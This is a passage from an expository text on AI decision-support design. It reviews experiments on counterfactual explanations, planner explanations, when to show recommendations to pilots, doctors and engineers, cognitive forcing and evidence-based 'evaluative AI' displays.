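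Such links can also help the engineer. If the shop stores copies of its most popular pages, the connections might fall to 300, which might in turn reduce the response time to 3.5 seconds. That would bring the score to 7 + 3 = 10 and stop the alarm, although neither change would be enough alone. The explanation changes one number in a formula and keeps the others fixed, whereas an intervention, meaning an action in the world, can change the others too. Predicting its effects requires a causal model, which describes what affects what.

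Researchers have produced more than 350 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, many of them meant to help people reverse decisions such as a refused loan. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos note in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* that critics say such advice often wrongly assumes that features are independent. Some methods now use causal models to avoid this mistake, but a causal model of an applicant's finances would still not show that the applicant has to look after a child and so cannot work more shifts.

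### Advice that misses a person's circumstances

Upadhyay and her co-authors tested what happens when advice leaves out something of this kind. Participants played career counsellors for students whom a company had turned down for an internship. Each student had a rating of 0 to 5 stars in four skills, and the company used a formula that weighted the skills differently to decide whom to accept. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The students were struggling to pay their rent and needed the paid internship soon, so participants earned a larger bonus for plans that took less time. Neither the formula nor the explanations took account of this urgency or the course timetable.

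In the first experiment, some cases came with a counterfactual explanation, which gave the star ratings of an application that would have succeeded. Others came with a list of the three most important skills in order. The second experiment compared this list with bars that showed how important each skill was, and the third compared it with two counterfactual explanations side by side. In some cases the timetable suited the advice. In others, following the advice directly took three semesters although a two-semester plan existed. The last column below covers only these unsuitable timetables and only applications that succeeded, so 2 is the best possible figure and 3 the worst:

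| Experiment | Feedback | Applications accepted | Semesters needed when the timetable did not suit the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.90 |
| | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.47 |
| 2 (100 people) | Importance bars | 81.0% | 2.62 |
| | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.52 |
| 3 (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.95 |
| | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.36 |

The ranked list led to significantly faster plans in all three experiments when the timetable did not suit the advice. Most participants who saw a counterfactual explanation chose exactly the courses it implied, even if this meant a third semester. Participants who saw the list more often chose the second most important skill because its courses came earlier. When the timetable suited the advice, a single counterfactual led to slightly faster plans than the list (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

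The researchers designed the unsuitable timetables to make the advice fail, so the experiments show that such failures can happen but not how often they do. Two counterfactuals, however, led to significantly more acceptances than the list, and when the timetable suited only one of the two counterfactuals, participants usually followed it and finished sooner than with the list. A higher chance of success may not be worth a later start if the delay would do serious harm, as it could for a student facing eviction. About three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the more detailed feedback to the list, even in the experiments where it led them to slower plans.

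Designers can also have a system ask people about their circumstances before it gives advice. GAM Coach, a tool by Upadhyay and colleagues, lets users say which features they would find hard to change and what range of values they would accept. Its method works only for fairly simple models and assumes that features are independent. People may also not think of a constraint until they see a plan that breaks it, which is a reason to let them respond to the plan.

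### Asking a planner about an alternative

Many problems need a sequence of actions, and automated planners are programs that search for one. Language-model agents write plans as text, but a classical planner works from an explicit model in which every action has a cost, conditions that must hold before it can happen, and effects. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona. Sending an ambulance to a site requires an available ambulance and a connecting road, and puts the ambulance at the site. The planner checks the chief's plan, suggests steps and shows which resources are free, while the chief stays in charge. Grover and colleagues tested these functions in a similar system that helps graduate students plan their studies. Users finished planning sooner and were more satisfied when the system checked their plans and suggested steps,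 but this does not show that their plans were better.

A chief who dislikes the suggested plan will usually have something else in mind. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X*, extended the system so that the chief can ask about that alternative and receive a contrastive explanation. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The chief enters the alternative, which may be only a few actions and their order.
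2. The planner looks for a complete plan that includes those actions in that order.
3. If there is no such plan, the system reports a fact that rules the alternative out. If there is one but it costs more, the system reports the extra cost, and the chief can choose it anyway.
4. The system offers a revised plan that keeps as much of the alternative as possible, or asks the chief which parts to keep.

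In the worked example, the suggested plan for a small fire sends small fire engines and has the chief address the media. The chief wants to send big engines and also post on social media. The system replies that once the chief posts on social media, the condition for addressing the media no longer holds. The designers reasoned that journalists would pick up the news from the post, so their model treats a separate address as impossible, although they considered it only unnecessary. A chief who still has good reasons to speak to reporters can at least see which rule to dispute.

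That reply is the shortest explanation that rules out the alternative, so it leaves out the fact that, in this model, the chief also cannot send both kinds of engine. A chief who dropped the social media post and tried again would run into that second conflict.

Valmeekam and colleagues built three ways to revise the plan. The first finds the plan closest to the alternative. In the example, it keeps the original plan's small engines and media address and drops the two actions the chief wanted to add. The second shows the chief each set of conflicting actions and asks which to give up. The third lists the largest possible combinations, such as big engines with a media address. The second and third give more information about what the chief wants, but they require searching through subsets of the proposed actions, and the number of subsets doubles with each added action. For the four actions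 in the example, each took about 30 seconds. Generating the explanation took 51 seconds, which may be acceptable while officials deliberate but would be a long wait during most emergencies.

### Correcting a difference between two models

The chief proposed an impossible plan because the chief's model of what the actions do differed from the planner's. Model reconciliation is a method of explanation that finds and corrects such differences. The system keeps its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model, then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the suggested plan look best. In RADAR, the corrections have to show that the plan is at least as good as every other, while in RADAR-X they only have to address the alternative the person proposed, so the explanation can be shorter.

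Formally, let E be a set of corrections to the person's model M_H, and let C\* be the cost of the planner's best plan in its own model. The contrastive explanation is the smallest E for which every plan π′ the person has in mind satisfies C(π′, M_H + E) ≥ C\*. Once the person accepts these corrections, no alternative they had in mind appears to have a lower cost than the planner's plan. Valmeekam and colleagues focus on alternatives that turn out to be impossible, which they represent as having infinite cost.

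In the outage example, the engineer might ask why they can't make both repairs at once. Suppose that adding capacity means restarting the database, and that a rollback needs the database to be running. If the engineer didn't know about the restart, that fact is all the explanation they need. But the engineer might know that the shop has just bought a tool that adds capacity without a restart. In that case the planner's model needs correcting, and a good explanation of the wrong model could lead the engineer to abandon a better plan. Grover and colleagues recognise that people may know things the planner does not, and want users to be able to update its rules.

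RADAR-X also assumes that the system has the person's model beforehand. Designers can instead assume that the person knows nothing, but then the system may explain many things the person already knows.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether people would ask about alternatives. They gave 35 students a simple transport problem with two facts left out. The students chose a plan, then saw a different one from the system, which seemed not to work because they lacked those facts. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 20 asked why the system had suggested its plan and 12 asked why it had not suggested theirs. Students who asked the first question received both missing facts at once. Those who asked the second received one fact, and the other if they asked for more. Of the students who received the facts one at a time, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who received both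 together.

This may mean that people take in explanations better in small pieces. However, the groups were small and the students chose their own questions, so those who asked about their own plan may have differed from the rest in other ways. The system's plan was also always right, so the study measured how well explanations persuade people to accept a good plan and could not show whether people would reject a bad one.

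### Explaining single steps when the planner is unreliable

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested people with a planner that was sometimes wrong. Participants played a chef in an online restaurant game and had to prepare several meals by set times. At each step, the planner recommended an action in one of three forms. The simplest gave only the action, such as chopping the tomato. A causal explanation added everything the action could contribute to, such as the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger. A subgoal-based explanation named only the meal the planner was working towards, such as the salad.

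The analysis included 105 people in seven groups of 15. Three groups had a planner that was always right, three had one that was right about 85% of the time, and one group had no advice. After a warning that the advice might be wrong, participants played two games with their group's form of help and then a final game without help.

People followed most of the unreliable planner's good recommendations with all three forms of advice. In one of the two games, those who saw subgoals avoided significantly more of its bad ones than either of the other groups did. The difference in the other game was not significant. Subgoals seem to have helped people reject bad advice without making them more suspicious of good advice, but each group had only 15 people and the result needs repeating.

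In the final game, people who had seen subgoals earlier delivered their meals with less delay than those who had received bare recommendations from the unreliable planner, even if their own planner had also been unreliable. Das and colleagues take this as evidence that subgoals teach people the task, but they report no significant advantage for subgoals over causal explanations or no advice.

In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short clips of the game and preferred subgoals to the other two forms. The clips showed only correct actions, so the preference does not show whether people valued subgoals for catching mistakes.

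The researchers created the bad recommendations by replacing the right action with one for a later meal, which probably favoured subgoals. A player told only to chop a tomato cannot easily see the mistake, but a player told to chop it for the salad can check the delivery times and see that the soup is due first. If the planner had recommended the wrong step for the right meal, the named meal would have matched the delivery times and given the player no reason for doubt.

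## Deciding whether the person or the system goes first

Players in the restaurant game saw the planner's advice before they had thought about their own next step. A designer can also show a recommendation later, or show comments only after the person has proposed something. For the engineer in the outage example, there are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the engineer does | Where the time goes |
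|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | Reads "roll back" and accepts or rejects it | Checking the advice |
| Answer first | Chooses a repair, then sees the system's choice and may switch | Working out an answer alone, then comparing the two |
| Critique | Enters a repair and reads any objections | Drafting a plan, then dealing with objections |
| Support at each stage | Uses the system to gather facts and compare repairs, then chooses | Gathering facts, partly before anything goes wrong |

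Having the system recommend first looks quickest, because the engineer only has to say yes or no. Experiments with airline pilots gave early evidence of how this order changes the rest of the analysis.

### Suggested routes and storm forecasts

Airline crews often change their route in mid-flight to avoid storms. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) compared three versions of a computer tool for planning these changes. Thirty airline pilots, ten randomly assigned to each version, worked through the same four cases. In the simplest version, pilots sketched routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version could also suggest a route if the pilot asked for one and set limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also displayed a suggested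 route as soon as each case began.

In the first case the suggestion was reasonable. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms, but most of the sketchers stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud, and they attribute the difference to what each version led the pilots to look at. Sketchers had to choose their route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the direct leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a finished route checked it on the national map, where it looked fine.

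The second case showed the value of the computer's help. Four of the ten sketchers flew south of the storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. In the other two groups, 19 of the 20 pilots went north, which was the better direction.

In the third case, the computer suggested a poor route. It treated forecasts as certain, and the route ran between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have grown and merged. A route farther west was better.

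| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out several routes in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one general direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan (four instead of one). With groups of ten, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference (by Fisher's exact test), so the count alone is weak evidence.

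Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion worked out an alternative in detail, so they were not accepting it blindly. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence on part of it and returned to the suggestion, without considering how uncertain the weather around the suggested route was. They treated the suggestion as the default and judged the alternative more strictly. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "over-reliance" too shallow an explanation.

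An early recommendation works well when good options are hard to find but easy to check, as in the second case. It works poorly for the third kind of problem, because the fault lay in an assumption that was not visible in the finished route.

### Showing the state or commanding an action

A system can also go first without recommending an action. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots find the change hard to sense. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) explains that ordinary sensors detect the ice itself, and describes a system meant to measure how the ice affects the aircraft and tell the crew.

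Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two displays for a system of this kind. A status display showed the aircraft's icing state, and a command display showed what the pilot should do. The 27 pilots, nine with each display and nine with neither, flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. They were tested with variations in the aid's accuracy, the familiarity of the icing condition, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

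Status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A likely reason is that a pilot with a wrong status report still has to work out the response, which a command would have supplied, and so has another chance to notice that the report does not fit the aircraft's behaviour.

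Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But an imperfect command display can still have a lower expected loss. Suppose a correct command reduces the loss by 1 unit compared with a status display, and a wrong one increases it by 9. The command display is then better on average if it is right more than 90% of the time. However, few designers know how much a correct command helps or a wrong one harms, and an aid tested in familiar conditions may be much less reliable in the unfamiliar ones where pilots rely on it most.

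### Answering before the recommendation appears

Doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing, because they make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something of similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

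Some designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, in one version with a note when the system was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing. People had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two different designs. These are the averages for the choice of which ingredient to remove:

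| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but people still did far worse on these questions than those who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, a small difference that was not significant.

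Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since the system was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people under forcing chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. They seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. Forcing is worth using in a job where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. In the outage example, whether to use it depends on the losses from each kind of mistake.

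Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, though people did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The main evidence for a trade-off is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked their system more were less accurate when it was wrong. A comfortable design may make people careless, but people who fail to notice a system's mistakes also have less reason to dislike it.

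Forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to about 6% among the others, which was not a significant increase. Both groups gained by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

A rough calculation shows when answering first would save more time than it takes. Suppose again that the system has no data from the old servers but the engineer can see them. There is a 0.42 chance that they are failing, and in that case using this fact reduces the expected loss from 52.9 minutes to 20. That saves an average of 0.42 × 32.9, or about 13.8 minutes per outage. If answering first takes 2 minutes, it must raise the chance that the engineer uses the fact by at least 2/13.8, or about 14.5 percentage points. Answering first suits people who probably know something the system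 doesn't and can accept a short delay. It suits beginners less well because they may have no basis for an answer.

### When the first answer is the mistake

People who answer first may also become attached to their answer. In the third case, one of Layton's sketchers, working without any advice, chose each leg by avoiding the nearest storm and arrived at the poor eastern route. He never went back to compare it with the western route, which he said afterwards was clearly better. The trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea also did poorly.

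People clinging to wrong answers could explain part of the estimated fall from 72% to 67% in the meal experiment, but not all of it, because the estimate pools all three forcing designs and two of them didn't require anyone to state an answer. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after deciding alone than when they saw it first. This suggests that people use later advice to correct themselves, at least in some tasks.

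A designer worried about attachment can delay the suggestion instead. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in the meal experiment, so it provides no evidence that stating an answer works better than waiting, although a larger study might find a difference. The designer could also ask for a provisional answer and the finding that would change it. An engineer might write "database, unless the old servers are healthy". The best anaesthetists worked in much this way, but none of these experiments tested it as a way of presenting AI advice.

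### Proposing a plan for the system to criticise

A critiquing system also takes the person's answer as an input. If the engineer proposes adding capacity, the system can show that the errors began just after the release, and that the expected loss is 36 minutes, against 30 for rolling back. It can also be set to comment only on differences above 5 minutes. It would then flag the plan when the probability of a faulty release is 0.6, but not if it were 0.55, because the expected losses would be 34.25 minutes for adding capacity and 32.5 for rolling back.

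For a similar reason, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe changed ONCOCIN, a program that recommended chemotherapy treatments. Doctors disliked having to override it when they wanted a slightly different treatment. In *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983), they describe a version in which the doctor enters a treatment first and the program explains only the important differences from its own. The doctor has to write down a treatment anyway, so entering it first takes little extra time, and a doctor whose plan is sound can carry on without reading an explanation.

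A critique can also come before the plan is finished. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, studied a program for blood-bank technologists, who must identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack donated red cells. The technologists ruled out antibodies one by one on the screen, and the program commented when a step looked wrong. Those who received critiques made fewer wrong identifications than those who did not. An early comment lets the technologist correct an error before building further conclusions on it. But it also interrupts, so a program that often objects to sound steps would soon become a nuisance.

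Critiquing suits trained people whose plans are usually acceptable. It fails when the person and the system make the same error. If neither the engineer nor the system has thought of the company that processes card payments, the system won't object, and the engineer may take that as approval. A critique can also lead someone to abandon a good plan if it doesn't show which facts the system has left out.

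### Reasoning forward from the situation

A person who reads a recommendation first has to work backward to how it might follow from the facts. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, object that the system and the person then each make the whole decision separately and benefit little from working together. (This is Zelun Tony Zhang's group in Munich, not the SepsisLab team.) They propose that people instead reason forward from the facts to a decision, with help along the way. Miller's evaluative AI has a similar aim.

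The paper gives three conditions for coping with a system's errors. People should be able to notice an error with reasonable effort, correct it with reasonable effort, and complete the task without serious harm if they miss it. One of its examples is a tool that marks the parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, which pathologists then judge for themselves. Its designers tuned it to flag too many regions rather than too few. Pathologists need only a short look to dismiss a false alarm, but the third condition holds only as long as the tool misses very few tumours.

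A system can also give people facts about the situation alongside its recommendation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this with one-sentence explanations of the system's choice, using data from 180 people. Both kinds of help led to equivalent agreement on the final decisions, but people who saw the facts were less inclined to over-rely on the system and better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong. The data for the group with facts alone came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

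### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested forward support with 32 professional pilots, nearly all of them first officers. The task was to choose another airport when a flight could not reach its destination. The pilots sat at a flight simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports, with the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would remain. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

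- **No AI:** the table alone, available once the problem had occurred.
- **Recommendations:** the same table with up to three recommended airports, and coloured marks where an airport failed or barely met a criterion.
- **Continuous support:** the table and coloured marks during normal flight as well, adjusted when the pilot entered the type of emergency, but no recommendation.
- **Both:** continuous support in normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency.

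Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing. In the Hamburg case the system recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good ground connections. It had no data on traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table. They counted a pilot as over-relying if he or she chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

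| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI. The groups are too small to show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The pilots' comments still support the idea that forward reasoning helped. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of traffic, and both were among the three who had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

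Continuous support also influenced pilots' judgement, since choosing what to highlight can steer a decision almost the way a recommendation does. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots without AI barely mentioned these runways. Many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe, and one pilot gave the marks as the reason for looking at Hanover.

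Recommendations alone did not save time compared with continuous support. After the engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations alone than without AI, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support, and 119 seconds sooner with both. The 85-second difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, which was also only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm an idea they already had. In the Hamburg case, where nobody was in a hurry, the times did not differ significantly.

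These times start when the pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, so they exclude the attention that pilots with continuous support had already given to the table during normal flight. A crew on a quiet stretch of a long flight may be able to spare that attention easily, but an engineer responsible for hundreds of servers could not prepare for every possible failure in the same way.

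In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen found recommendations useful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some suggested showing recommendations only after the crew had made its own decision. One compared this to cockpit discipline, in which the captain should let the first officer speak first, because a first officer who hears the captain name an airport will probably agree.

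A recommendation that comes after a person has formed a view can still give false reassurance. Pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and some relaxed them until the system recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot who could not get the system to do this thought further about the decision.

In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) recommends supporting the earlier steps first and introducing any recommendation towards the end. This suits decisions that people can partly prepare for, but works less well when the preparation does not fit the problem. Most pilots had used the quiet part of the flight to plan for an urgent landing at the nearest suitable airport. When Hamburg closed, they needed an airport close to Hamburg, and much of that planning was no use.

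## Showing evidence for and against each option

Even a delayed recommendation gives the person an answer. Tim Miller's evaluative AI usually leaves the answer to the person, who picks an option to consider, looks at the evidence for and against it, and then decides or moves on to another option.

### Miller's objections to recommendations

Miller objects that a recommendation with reasons amounts to a case for one answer. If the engineer asks why the system recommends rolling back rather than adding capacity, a contrastive explanation lists points for the rollback and against adding capacity. It leaves out any reasons for adding capacity, which an engineer with doubts most needs to see. The system also keeps control, because it selects which option to explain. Miller finds the same fault in cognitive forcing, since the explanation still covers only the machine's answer, even if that answer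 appears later.

Miller also thinks recommendations fit badly with how people reason. The best of the trainee anaesthetists Rudolph studied tried to refute their own early guesses, but Miller points out that systems rarely supply evidence against their own recommendations.

Rudolph's result supports only part of the proposal. Keeping an open mind about every option did little to help the trainees, so a screen that spreads attention evenly across the options might not help much either. A recommendation could also serve as the early guess, as long as the system listed the evidence against it.

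Miller compares the two designs to a pair of friends. Bluster announces an answer and justifies it, while Prudence asks what you propose and comments on it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would choose at work, and Miller expects many users to prefer the design that takes less effort.

### From seven diagnoses to three

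Miller illustrates the approach with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The user has a magnified photograph, some facts about the patient and seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights three likely ones: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). It does not show which of the three is most likely.

The user then selects a diagnosis to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. The asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The user weighs these points, adds any information the system lacks, and can examine the other diagnoses the same way. Miller made up the case and notes that these three diagnoses would be an unlikely shortlist in practice.

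A system could shortlist every option whose probability is close to that of the most likely one. Miller suggests perhaps hiding the probabilities, because people could fixate on the highest figure as they do on a recommendation. He also describes a design in which the user picks the findings they consider important and sees which diagnoses those findings support. In another design, the system comments only when it strongly disagrees with the user's choice, much like a critiquing system.

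### Putting a number on a finding

A list of points for and against is of limited use unless people can tell strong points from weak ones. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured strength with the weight of evidence. For a finding e and a hypothesis h, it is:

weight = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, P(e | not h) is its probability if the hypothesis is false, and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

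The logarithm lets people combine findings by adding. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Adding the weight of a finding to the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) gives the new log-odds. In the outage example, the failures on the old servers change the case against the release as follows:

1. Before the finding, the odds of a faulty release are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the log-odds are ln 1.5 = 0.41.
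2. The finding has a probability of 0.1 if the release is at fault and 0.9 if the database is. Its weight is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20.
3. The new log-odds are 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79.
4. Converting back gives odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of 1/7, the same answer as Bayes' rule gave.

With only two hypotheses, the same finding has a weight of +2.20 for the database. If the old servers had been healthy, the signs would have been reversed.

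The starting figure of 0.6 can be broken down in the same way. Suppose that a faulty release caused a quarter of the shop's similar outages in the past. Suppose also that errors begin just after a release in 90% of the outages that a release causes, and in 20% of those that the database causes. The evidence on the release would then look like this:

| | Weight for a faulty release |
|---|---|
| A release caused one in four past outages | −1.10 |
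| Errors began just after the release | +1.50 |
| The old servers are failing too | −2.20 |
| Total before rounding | −1.79 |

This table is more useful to the engineer than the probability of 1/7 alone. It shows that the timing of the errors does point to the release, but that the evidence from the old servers outweighs it. It also shows which figure to question.

### Estimates and double counting

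Every weight in such a table depends on two estimated probabilities, and a shop that has had eight outages cannot estimate either of them well. Some estimation errors don't change which repair is better. If the old servers failed in 30% of release-related outages instead of 10%, the weight of the finding would shrink from −2.20 to −1.10. The probability of a faulty release would be 1/3, still low enough to make adding capacity the better repair.

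Double counting can do more damage. Adding weights is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that once you know which hypothesis is true, one finding gives you no information about another. Earlier, an unsuccessful search for known bugs lowered the probability of a faulty release from 0.6 to 0.55, which still justified a rollback. The weight of that result is ln(0.8/1) = −0.22. If two engineers search the same list and both enter "nothing found", a system that treats these as separate findings adds −0.22 twice, and the probability falls to 0.49. That is below the threshold of 0.53, so adding capacity now looks better, even though the second search added no information.

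Le and colleagues estimated their weights with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that assumes this kind of independence. They trained it on house sales to estimate how each feature varies among cheap, medium-priced and expensive houses. But well-built houses probably tend to have good kitchens too, so the model may count a single advantage twice. With three or more hypotheses, the simple sum is only approximate even if the findings are independent under each hypothesis, because they can still be correlated under "not h", which combines several hypotheses.

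A person can correct some of this. Le and colleagues represent the person's view of a feature's importance as a multiplier on its weight. A doctor who sees that a skin-cancer program has given a high weight to dense hair in the photograph can in effect multiply that weight by zero. An engineer who spots a duplicate entry could do the same, but only if the system lists the findings separately.

### Judging house prices

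Le and colleagues tested whether such displays improve decisions. Their 302 participants, who were not property experts, judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high sale price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and quality of construction, and divided 100 points of probability among the three prices. The model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six. Each participant used one of three displays:

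- **Recommendation:** the model's predicted price, with the weight of each feature for that price.
- **Unlabelled evidence:** the same weights, without saying which price they referred to.
- **Evidence for every price:** a menu from which participants could choose any price and see the weights for it, with no prediction.

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the probability people gave their answer and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

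| | Recommendation | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every price led to significantly better Brier scores than either of the other displays. Compared with showing a recommendation, it reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points but increased under-reliance by about 7 points. The times did not differ significantly. Even the best group did not score well, since someone who always gave their answer a probability of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25.

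In Le and colleagues' formulas, every wrong answer counts as over-reliance if the model was wrong and as under-reliance if the model was right. Their figures therefore imply that people answered correctly for about 54% of the houses with the recommendation, 52% with unlabelled evidence and 61% with evidence for every price.

That advantage depends on how often the model is wrong. If the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same, showing the recommendation would lead to more right answers than hiding it once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The rates might well change, because people who notice that a model is usually right may follow it more. Many systems in use are more accurate than 76%, and this experiment does not show that hiding their recommendations would help.

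A second experiment asked 95 new participants to explain their answers in writing. Those who could see evidence for every price usually mentioned it. Those shown unlabelled evidence often ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses. In the nutrition quiz, by contrast, people learned well from explanations alone. Le and colleagues suggest that the link from explanation to answer was easier to see in the quiz.

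Some participants also noticed when the evidence was evenly balanced and said they were unsure between two prices. The recommendation display gave them little chance to do this. But for one expensive house, every feature favoured a medium price and the evidence against a high price was strong. All the participants who saw this evidence wrongly chose medium. People can rely too much on a model even without seeing its prediction, because the evidence comes from the same model and can be just as wrong.

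Miller expects evaluative AI to give people more control, but also to be less popular because it takes more effort. In the first experiment, however, Le and colleagues found no significant difference between the recommendation and the evidence for every price in ratings of control, difficulty, trust or willingness to use the system often. Each participant used only one display, so they had nothing to compare it with.

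### Evidence from pictures and text

Unlike the data on a house, a photograph of a mole does not come as a short list of numbers. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that finds recognisable concepts in an image and shows how each one counts for or against every possible diagnosis. Its web application for skin cancer, EvaSKan, turns Miller's mock-up into something a doctor could use. The doctor has to check whether each concept is really in the image and whether it deserves its weight. A display that highlights the relevant patch of skin helps with the first check, but the second requires medical knowledge.

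A language model can also put the evidence into words. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues) describes a system that helps people classify job advertisements. Several explanation methods score how much each word contributes to each possible job title, on a scale from −1 to +1. Words that score above a chosen cut-off become pros, words that score below the negative of that cut-off become cons, and the rest are neutral. The system measures how much the methods agree, and a language model presents the results in conversation. The model might tell a user that an advertisement could be for a data scientist because it contains "data", although it doesn't mention Python or R.

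These scores describe how words affect the classifier, so even though they cover every option, they are closer to a recommendation rationale than to evidence about the job. This is true even when the methods agree, because they all analyse the same classifier. If it has learned a misleading pattern, the scores from every method may accurately reflect it.

### Where the ship is going and whether to stop it

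In the house-price task, the judgement was also the final answer. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), 275 participants saw a ship's route on a map, judged which of three ports it was heading for, and then decided whether to send the Coast Guard to investigate possible illegal activity.

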